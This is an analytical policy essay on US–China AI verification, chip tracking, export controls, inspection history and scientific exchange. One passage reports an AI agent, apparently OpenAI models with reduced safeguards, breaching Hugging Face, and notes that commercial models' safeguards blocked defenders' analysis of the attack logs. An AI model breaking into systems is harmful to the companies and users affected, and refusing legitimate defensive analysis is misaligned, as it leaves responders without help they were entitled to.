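| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | Nothing, since it needs no consent | In use |

Security features inside chips work poorly between rivals, whichever side makes the chips. If a Chinese data centre uses Nvidia chips that log their own activity, Chinese officials have to trust that the logging does nothing else; if it uses Huawei chips, American officials have to trust that the log is true. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this method. The export controls may make the problem harder by pushing Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, which American officials can't vouch for. They would have this effect whatever reason Washington gave for them.

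Verification methods that rely on people rather than hardware raise the same problem. Foreign intelligence officers can use a channel for reporting violations to foreigners to meet the Chinese engineers who report them. Only national intelligence does not require consent, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how effective it would be against AI violations.

### Location checks in exported chips

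American lawmakers have proposed using one of these methods for a different purpose, to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a chip could prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends a signal, the chip returns an answer that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out all of mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because a congested network also causes delay. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since another machine can then answer for it.

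In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to have regulators track exported chips and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. A related bill, the Chip Security Act, followed in May with Foster as a cosponsor.

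### Nvidia's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip Washington had just allowed it to sell to China again. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned the lawmakers' proposals.

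Americans' public statements gave the regulator some basis for both claims, but neither shows that the H20 contained a back door. Paul Triolo, the adviser on China who criticised the chip thresholds, was sceptical that there was a deliberate back door because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a quotation that a reader posted under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

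Nvidia immediately denied the accusation, saying its chips had no back doors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company added that its chips should never have such features. The denial could do little to resolve the matter, because a company hiding a back door would have denied it too, and Chinese officials had no agreed way to check.

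Within two weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the advice was strongest for government and national security work. A back door would do the most harm there, so the pattern fits a real security fear. It also fits industrial policy, because a government trying to help its own chipmakers can most easily direct the purchases of state bodies.

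The later history of the more powerful H200 suggests that officials were weighing several aims:

- In January 2026, China approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).
- The August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came to only about 10,000 chips each, although Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered some two million in January. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* adds that Beijing wanted the chips kept in Hong Kong.
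- Nvidia then had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, and Beijing's restrictions were holding up the sales, according to Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

Chinese officials probably wouldn't have approved 400,000 American chips if they had been sure the chips contained back doors. Keeping chips in Hong Kong would also do little against a back door, because an American could switch off or spy on a chip there as easily as one in Shanghai. It would do more to protect sales of Chinese chips on the mainland. The record doesn't show how much of Beijing's caution came from fear of American hardware.

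The case is still a warning for verification. Chinese officials objected publicly to tracking before Congress had required it, and they could point to American lawmakers' own plans. Their complaint was about what the device could do. A more honest explanation would not have helped, because the sponsors of the tracking proposals openly described them as a way to enforce export controls.

### One device for export control and treaty monitoring

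Verifying a treaty that limited AI training would require knowing where the chips are, and the same exchange of signals could provide that information. The latest public version of the bill is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current user, and a treaty's chip register would need much the same entries.

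The differences are in who controls the information and whom the rules cover. The amendment would give the data to one government and exempt chips inside the United States, where a Chinese negotiator would most want to look. It would also let the Secretary vary the requirements by region, and it lists "United States technology leadership" among the aims of later improvements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), in which its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race".

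The amendment only partly addresses the fear of remote shutdown. It would not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working in the wrong place, but it would not ban such requirements either. The Secretary would also have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and could later require improved mechanisms. A Chinese official who remembers Foster's first outline might believe these powers could lead to a kill switch, even if an American lawyer might find that far-fetched.

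The choice of mechanism also affects how useful the system would be for verifying a treaty. The permitted mechanisms include signals, audits at the buyer's site and statements by reliable companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims legal expertise but makes the sound objection that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random. A data centre operator who knows when auditors will arrive can move chips out beforehand. A system built to enforce export controls may therefore arouse suspicion abroad and still be too weak to verify an agreement.

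The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Nvidia representatives privately told Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. Such disclosures make public reassurance about chips less persuasive in Beijing, even though being able to add tracking does not mean Nvidia has secretly done so.

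Congress may soon make the proposed tracking rule law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections in July to adding three export control measures, including the tracking rule, to the defence bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed for the package, which would put the tracking rule in the same law as a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

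Some supporters of AI safety want to combine the two uses. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, backs the Chip Security Act as a measure against smuggling. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty that would build on the existing export controls and let only countries with approved safety rules import advanced chips. Its inspectors would look for tampering with features such as location tracking, and their findings would also show whether anyone had diverted chips in breach of the controls. Belfield sees access to chips as an incentive to join. An official who regards the controls as containment would see the same design as a request to help enforce them.

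There is a serious argument for linking export controls to verification. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace blanket bans with checks on how buyers use exported chips, and the original House version of the U.S. *Chip Security Act* (2025) raised the possibility of "increased flexibility in export controls". A buyer might accept a tracker in return for chips it could not otherwise get. China's response to the H20 is poor evidence of whether buyers would accept that bargain, because Washington had already agreed to allow the chip's sale without a tracker.

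### The UN inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its staff, equipment and intelligence. Governments lent it experts and kept paying their salaries, and an American U-2 aircraft took photographs for it.

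UNSCOM also put cameras in Iraqi factories and sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, used this system for three years to hide equipment that listened to Iraqi military communications. The Chinese regulator suspected that the H20 contained something similar, a monitoring device with a secret second use.

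UNSCOM also had its own eavesdropping operation. Scott Ritter, one of its chief inspectors, later described how UNSCOM worked with American, British and Israeli intelligence to learn where Iraq was hiding weapons. Inspectors suspected that the units guarding Saddam Hussein were hiding them, so information that helped find a weapon could also help find him. Even inspectors with no hidden purpose would have collected some of this information.

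Iraq was obstructing the inspectors before any of these spying operations began. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying nuclear equipment. But Iraq later used the accusation of spying to justify specific refusals. It expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and blocked a team led by Ritter in January 1998. It ended cooperation that October, and UNSCOM withdrew in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The main newspaper reports on the spying appeared over the next three months, too late to have caused the withdrawal, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years.

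In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, designed to prevent a repetition. Its inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The UN recruited them from many countries and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give none in return.

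Even after these changes, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until September 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion. Blix then reported prompt access to the sites his teams wanted to see. The redesign had removed many opportunities for spying, but Saddam still accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003. The threat of force probably did more than the redesign to get them into Iraq. Nobody could force China to accept inspectors in that way, so its agreement would depend more on the inspectors' independence.

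### Why distrust did not stop US–Soviet inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War because each suspected the other of cheating and distrusted its promises. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah.

Distrust of inspection itself, by contrast, helped to limit the 1963 test ban to what each side could check without entering the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each country fly over the other as a spying scheme. In the 1963 talks, Washington wanted about seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. The governments gave up on a complete ban and signed one that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Fear of espionage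 was one of several reasons for the narrower agreement.

Even after Moscow had accepted inspectors, their equipment could cause disputes. In early 1990 the Americans installed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk to check that missiles leaving the factory were of a permitted type. Soviet officials objected to how it would operate and shipped missiles unscanned until the two sides agreed on procedures.

The argument that states verify because they distrust each other holds when they can check from outside, or when the inspected side can examine the equipment and limit what it records. It is weaker when the inspected side has to trust a rival's device without being able to check it, as in much of AI verification today. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a missile inspector can't leave with the missile. The inspected country therefore risks more from a dishonest inspector,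 and under Kydd's theory it needs more trust before it will cooperate.

### Equipment that both sides can examine

Some designs are meant to work regardless of the supplier's motives. Baker and colleagues favour monitoring devices outside the AI chip, because engineers can keep them simple and both sides can vet them. Their proposals include dedicated security hardware with published designs, and small computing clusters that both governments guard. If a device could also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. This would address the Chinese fear of remote shutdown more directly than a promise from Nvidia could.

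Random selection can also help. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 monitoring devices and has hidden a back door in 20 of them. If the inspected country picks ten at random and takes them apart, the chance that it misses all the altered ones is only about 10 per cent. If all 100 have the back door, taking one apart is enough. The calculation assumes that engineers will recognise a back door, which is difficult in a modern chip with billions of components. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip and checking it against its design as an open problem.

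British and Norwegian scientists jointly built a detector meant to show whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the contents. Because the two countries are allies, the project tested the engineering more than it tested whether joint construction can overcome suspicion.

For AI, the closest equivalent is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor placed next to an AI chip to check its work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable network taps still had to be designed and manufactured. They expect states to find ways around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research has advanced considerably. A FlexHEG device could also control which other chips its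 chip may communicate with, so it would need the same protection against misuse as a kill switch.

The methods that require the least trust are thus the furthest from use. Inspectors could start now, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. But more access is what a suspicious government least wants to give. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US–China treaty with this difficulty. The treaty assumes little trust and lets each country do its own checking, but inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The draft also includes export controls on chips, but China would have less reason to see them as containment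 because it would share control of the council that decides how to apply them.

A cruder device may be easier to accept in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with the outside. The slow link can carry a model's answers to its users but is far too slow for the constant exchange of updates needed for training across many such groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the site but not read any code, and the technology needs only minor changes. The host country's engineers could build the link and let the inspectors measure its speed, so neither side would have to install a chip it couldn't examine.

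## Assessing the damage to scientific exchange

Thousands of researchers decide for themselves whether to work with someone in the other country, unlike inspections, which need government approval. A professor who fears an investigation can drop a Chinese co-author without telling anyone why. Suspicion can therefore reduce scientific exchange even while both governments say they want to talk.

### How suspicion reaches researchers

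Visas are the most obvious obstacle. In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Biden kept the ban. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but by August Trump was saying that 600,000 of them were welcome. Students considering a five-year doctorate in the US have reason to worry that the policy will change again before they finish.

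Beijing discourages travel too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that Washington would detain executives to use as bargaining chips. The fear of detention resembles a perception of pretext, because it assumes an American arrest would have a hidden purpose.

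Export law also affects universities. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in a US laboratory. The rule exempts published research, but cautious institutions can go further than the law requires. In May 2019, after the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering association IEEE stopped the company's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

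The two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI. Researchers therefore can't cite it as official approval for working together on AI safety.

Some researchers may also fear being seen to cooperate. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, wrote in September 2026 that experts should be able to join technical discussions without worrying that this will make later travel or academic exchange harder. Xiao gives no examples of this happening, but the fear can deter researchers from taking part even if it is exaggerated. In their introduction to CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (2024), Scott Kennedy of CSIS and Yu Tiejun of Peking University call the "securitization of everything" the main obstacle to lasting scholarly ties. The volume also has chapters on China's data rules, which make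 research there harder for foreigners.

### What the American investigations cost

The best measurements concern American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and technology transfer. In August 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned money or activities in China.

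*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on scientists who were mostly not under investigation. It followed 35,140 life scientists in the US who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 others who had foreign co-authors but none in China. It used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' output changed after 2018. The scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers than they otherwise would have, and citations to their papers fell by 10.1 per cent.

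The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators. Both patterns suggest that the investigations contributed to it, though China's long pandemic closure could have added to the later losses. The citation figure may overstate the loss of useful science, because a paper without a Chinese co-author may attract fewer citations from China even if it is just as good. But joint projects take years to produce papers, so the data would miss many projects that scientists never started. Several of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed said they were less willing to begin new work with people in China.

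A later study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers the fields closer to AI. It matched 6,926 US-based scientists and engineers who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar ones whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year, relative to the second. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the second. These departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

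Many of the scientists changed their research topics. This reduced the loss of funding in less sensitive fields, but in the most sensitive ones, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, those who moved furthest from their old topics lost even more. An engineer who works on secure chips for verification would probably be in one of the most sensitive fields.

Some of these scientists may have stopped applying for grants, so the fall in funding doesn't show that agencies rejected them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of Chinese-American scientists, found that some, especially in engineering and computer science, considered avoiding federal grants because they feared federal investigation. Junior faculty were especially likely to think about leaving the country. The fear may also outlast the policy. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, acknowledging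 that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

Joint US–China research was already declining before the chip controls. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that joint papers had fallen by 2021, and attributed the fall more to politics than to the pandemic. AI was a partial exception. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that joint US–China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though they grew by only about 2 per cent in the final year. WIRED later found that about 3 per cent of more than 5,000 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, much the same share as in 2024. Neither count separates safety research from the rest, and a steady share could hide a decline in sensitive subjects.

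All these studies measure the effects of American suspicion of Chinese ties. None measures whether Chinese scientists believe Washington's reasons are a pretext. Describing the chip controls as a competitive measure would do little for a professor in Michigan who fears the FBI, but clearly stating which contacts are lawful might help.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese nuclear scientists once worked together on safety, and the way their exchange ended shows how lasting the damage can be. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the exchange, so he has a stake in defending it.

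The cooperation began in 1984 with safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they later formed the core of China's safeguards system. That month Washington approved a programme that would include China's weapons scientists. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, build trust and eventually discuss weapons safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and a group of officials from six agencies supervised it.

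Within those limits, the scientists worked on protecting nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying agreements. Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) notes that Chinese weapons institutes had much less technical experience with arms control, so the exchange was partly meant to train them. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials and industry how to combine measurement, accounting and physical protection in one system.

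The same year, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories, because an informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China held classified details of American warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the exchange collapsed. American agencies and Congress discouraged it, and Beijing cut off contact with the laboratories for several years.

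An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that the espionage was real, but that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. That doesn't mean the secrets leaked through the exchange. According to *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts and noted their potential value for safety and nonproliferation. Neither point had much influence in Washington.

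In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. The general in charge of the Chinese programme would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the official responsible, could get Washington to agree to the first statement but not the second, and eventually said that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

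Hu explained why they wouldn't. Chinese media had spread the report's claims, and many people in China believed that their celebrated weapons scientists had succeeded by stealing. The scientists felt that even family and friends looked down on them. Americans had written the accusation for an American audience, but it humiliated the Chinese scientists whose consent Washington later needed.

This is a rare case in which a dispute over words blocked cooperation that officials on both sides wanted. It suggests that how a government describes its rival's motives can do harm apart from any restriction. However, named individuals were accused of theft, which is far more personal than a doubtful reason for a chip control.

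Civilian work did resume. Los Alamos led another demonstration of safeguards in Beijing in 2005. American and Chinese agencies then improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics, and in 2016 a jointly planned training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing. Hecker thinks the weapons laboratories benefited indirectly, through their civilian colleagues. But the direct exchange between weapons scientists never resumed, and the Americans lost one of their few ways to learn about China's weapons programme.

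### When rivals can share safety technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why governments sometimes help rivals to secure their nuclear weapons and sometimes refuse. Part of his answer is the complexity of the technology. A government can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and can't fully write down. Specialists need long contact to pass on that knowledge, which requires trust and creates more chances to reveal secrets.

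The main example is the permissive action link, an electronic or mechanical lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being used without a code. In the early 1960s these locks were fairly simple, and American officials could tell the Soviet Union about them without revealing a weapon design. Later versions were built deep into the warhead, so detailed help could have exposed how the warhead worked. China asked for help with the locks when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited its test site in the early 1980s. According to Hecker, the Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted.

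Ding's distinction helps explain where suspicion does the most harm. If a safety method is simple, a laboratory can publish it and a rival can use it without meeting anyone. A written test for whether a model helps with biological weapons may be simple enough to share this way, at least if it can be published without the dangerous details. But if a method depends on tacit knowledge, losing a visa or a professional friendship can stop the transfer. Hardware for monitoring data centres is likely to need personal contact, since engineers on both sides would have to examine it together.

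The contacts also have to exist before anyone needs them. Hecker's programme with Russian weapons scientists in the 1990s worked well partly because the scientists dealt with one another directly. Even well-meant controls can weaken an exchange. In the Chinese programme, closer official supervision led Los Alamos to lose its ties with weapons researchers several years before the Cox Report.

### AI safety institutes and unofficial dialogues

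In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of AI and, in some countries, tests advanced models. The network's members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. China's absence is weak evidence of damage from the chip controls, because China had no such institute then and the network had begun as a project of friendly governments.

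China introduced its own AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions centred at Tsinghua University. Its main task is to represent China abroad. It doesn't test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Its leaders include people who seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mostly because China wants a place in international discussions.

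This gives foreign institutes a contact, but the association's exact relationship to the government is ambiguous, and an American official could not assume that an agreement with it would bind a Chinese company. The United States, meanwhile, replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

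Unofficial exchange continued throughout. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew stronger while official cooperation broke down. Its main examples are the following:

- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, met five times from October 2023, in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.
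- Brookings and Tsinghua University held 12 rounds of talks and published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024, which they updated in January 2026.
- At a conference in Singapore in April 2025, researchers worked on a common list of priorities for safety research. It eventually had 88 signatories from 11 countries.
- On 10 March 2026, the American organisation that runs the International Dialogues met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced AI.

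The essay attributes this resilience partly to private funding. Foundations paid for much of the work, so it didn't depend on either president's goodwill. But a list of meetings can't show how many researchers stayed away, and those who attend are often the best connected and least likely to lose a visa.

### Whether unofficial exchange can replace official contact

Unofficial exchange lets scholars write a glossary, compare tests or agree that a risk is serious, all without any help from a government. They can also change what officials' advisers believe. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, but several visits and workshops persuaded them otherwise. Some of them later helped with preparations for the Olympics.

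But securing the Olympic sites required official agencies with access to the material. An incident channel likewise needs someone with the authority to answer it. Scientists met repeatedly during the 28 months without official AI talks, yet the governments didn't resume talks until the two presidents agreed to. The scientists may have made the resumed talks better informed, but there is no sign that they caused the talks to resume.

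US–China exchanges on nuclear policy have a longer record. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, reviewed years of semi-official nuclear dialogues between the two countries and, by Hecker's account, concluded that they had improved each side's understanding of the other but hadn't led to lasting policy change or reduced distrust much. In July 2026 experts from both countries still met at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing, although strategic competition had "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped to organise the meeting. Unofficial exchange had continued, but it hadn't replaced the official work the centre was built for.

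Unofficial dialogue still depends on governments to issue visas. Hecker's workshops moved almost entirely to China after Beijing tightened limits on Chinese participants' foreign travel in 2013. A government could quietly end such a dialogue by delaying a few visa applications.

### The Chinese model in the Hugging Face incident

Xiao offers a more recent example of countries depending on each other. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI later said its own models were responsible, including an unreleased one, and that it had reduced their safeguards for a test. Xiao writes that the agent was finally contained with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and takes this as evidence for international cooperation.

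Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a smaller role for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The report credits the model with analysing the attack, and separately describes the containment, in which the flaw was closed, machines were rebuilt and stolen credentials were replaced.

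Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also stresses that the company turned to the Chinese model only after American ones had failed. But nobody at Z.ai had to agree to help or even know about the attack, because anyone can download the model, including an attacker. The incident is good evidence that openly published technology can be useful across a political divide, though it is poor evidence about scientific exchange because no Chinese and American researchers had to trust one another.

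### Safety knowledge that also helps a rival

A serious objection to repairing scientific exchange is that knowledge about safety can also speed up a rival's progress. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. The method also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A more reliable model is easier for companies to sell and for armies to use.

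RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that the US may want, for its own sake, to make its competitor safer, as it did when it discussed nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. Because technical help could also improve Chinese AI, RAND suggests it may be safer to avoid technical matters and work on incident reporting and risk management procedures.

Whether an exchange is worthwhile depends on how its safety benefit compares with the harm from advancing a rival's AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method would reduce the yearly chance of an accident in a Chinese laboratory from 2 to 1 per cent, and that the accident would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. Sharing the method would then spare the United States an expected 10 units of harm a year. The United States should share it if the resulting advance in Chinese AI would do 3 units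 of harm a year, but not if it would do 15. Both the benefit and the harm would be smaller if Chinese researchers would soon have found the method themselves.

Nuclear safeguards pass this test easily, because better accounting for plutonium does not improve a warhead. Incident warnings probably pass it too. Protecting model weights from theft is harder to judge, because it would keep a dangerous model from criminals but also from American intelligence.

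Hecker's history gives the objection some support. He believes Chinese weapons scientists came to American laboratories mainly to learn how the institutions worked, and less to learn particular secrets. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. In October 1994, while Hecker and four colleagues were visiting that laboratory, its scientists tested a design for a more advanced generation of warheads without telling them. Limiting an exchange to safeguards can protect secrets, but visitors can still see how good research is organised.

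Ending the exchange didn't stop that learning either. Chinese scientists trained at American universities brought the same habits home, and China's weapons laboratory kept working with its Russian counterparts. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that their cooperation concentrated on weapons science and included little of the safeguards and nuclear security work that the Americans had pursued.

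## Weighing the case for keeping safety and competitive measures apart

The damage to agreements, inspections and research matters for policy only if a government can avoid some of it at a price worth paying. The case for separation says that it can. It is an argument about consequences, and it doesn't depend on bundling being dishonest. It has three premises:

1. Bundling makes a rival more likely to see a pretext than the restriction alone would.
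2. A rival that sees a pretext is less likely to accept valuable safety agreements.
3. The agreements lost in this way are worth more than whatever bundling gains.

Anyone who accepts all three claims should want the government to justify and administer safety and competitive measures separately, but refuting any one claim is enough to defeat the argument.

The claim that bundling adds to suspicion is plausible but uncertain. Beijing accused Washington of a pretext within a week of the first chip controls, which officials defended mainly on military grounds, so the suspicion didn't depend on an AI safety justification. But Chinese officials who think the controls are about power could still believe that Americans sincerely fear AI accidents. Once an American official cites the danger of accidents to defend a chip ban, that sincerity is harder to believe, and the next safety proposal looks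 more like another competitive measure.

The evidence that suspicion then prevents or ends agreements is indirect. It comes from treaty exits and a vaccination campaign, and the US–China record since 2022 is too short to confirm or refute the claim. Whether the harm exceeds the gain depends on several quantities, which can be combined in a simple test.

### The test and a worked case

Let *p*₁ be the chance of a safety agreement if the government separates its measures and *p*₂ the chance if it bundles them. Let *V* be the value of the agreement and *G* what the government gains by bundling. It should separate if

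(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V* > *G*

The chip controls stay in force in both cases, so the left side includes only the harm from the label or the shared legal instrument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 100, that its chance is 20 per cent if the measures are kept separate and 14 per cent if they are bundled, and that bundling brings gains worth 4. The expected loss from bundling is 0.06 × 100 = 6, so the government should keep the measures separate. If bundling lowers the chance only to 18 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and the government should bundle. The two options break even when the chances differ by four percentage points (*G* ÷ *V*). Nobody can estimate the chance of a US–China agreement that precisely, so the test can't settle the matter by calculation, but it shows what someone on either side has to believe.

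The gain from bundling, *G*, varies more than participants in the debate suggest. A safety label may win over legislators who wouldn't vote for a purely commercial restriction. If it raised the chance of passing a control from 70 to 75 per cent, and the control was worth 80, *G* would be 4. Bundling could also help a safety measure, if compulsory testing of American models could pass only as part of a bill that was tough on China. But sometimes bundling gains almost nothing. Officials already have a military argument for the chip controls, and would lose very little by leaving AI accidents out of a press release. When *G* is near zero, even a one-point difference in the chance of agreement favours separation. Bundling by careless wording is therefore much harder to defend than bundling to get a law passed.

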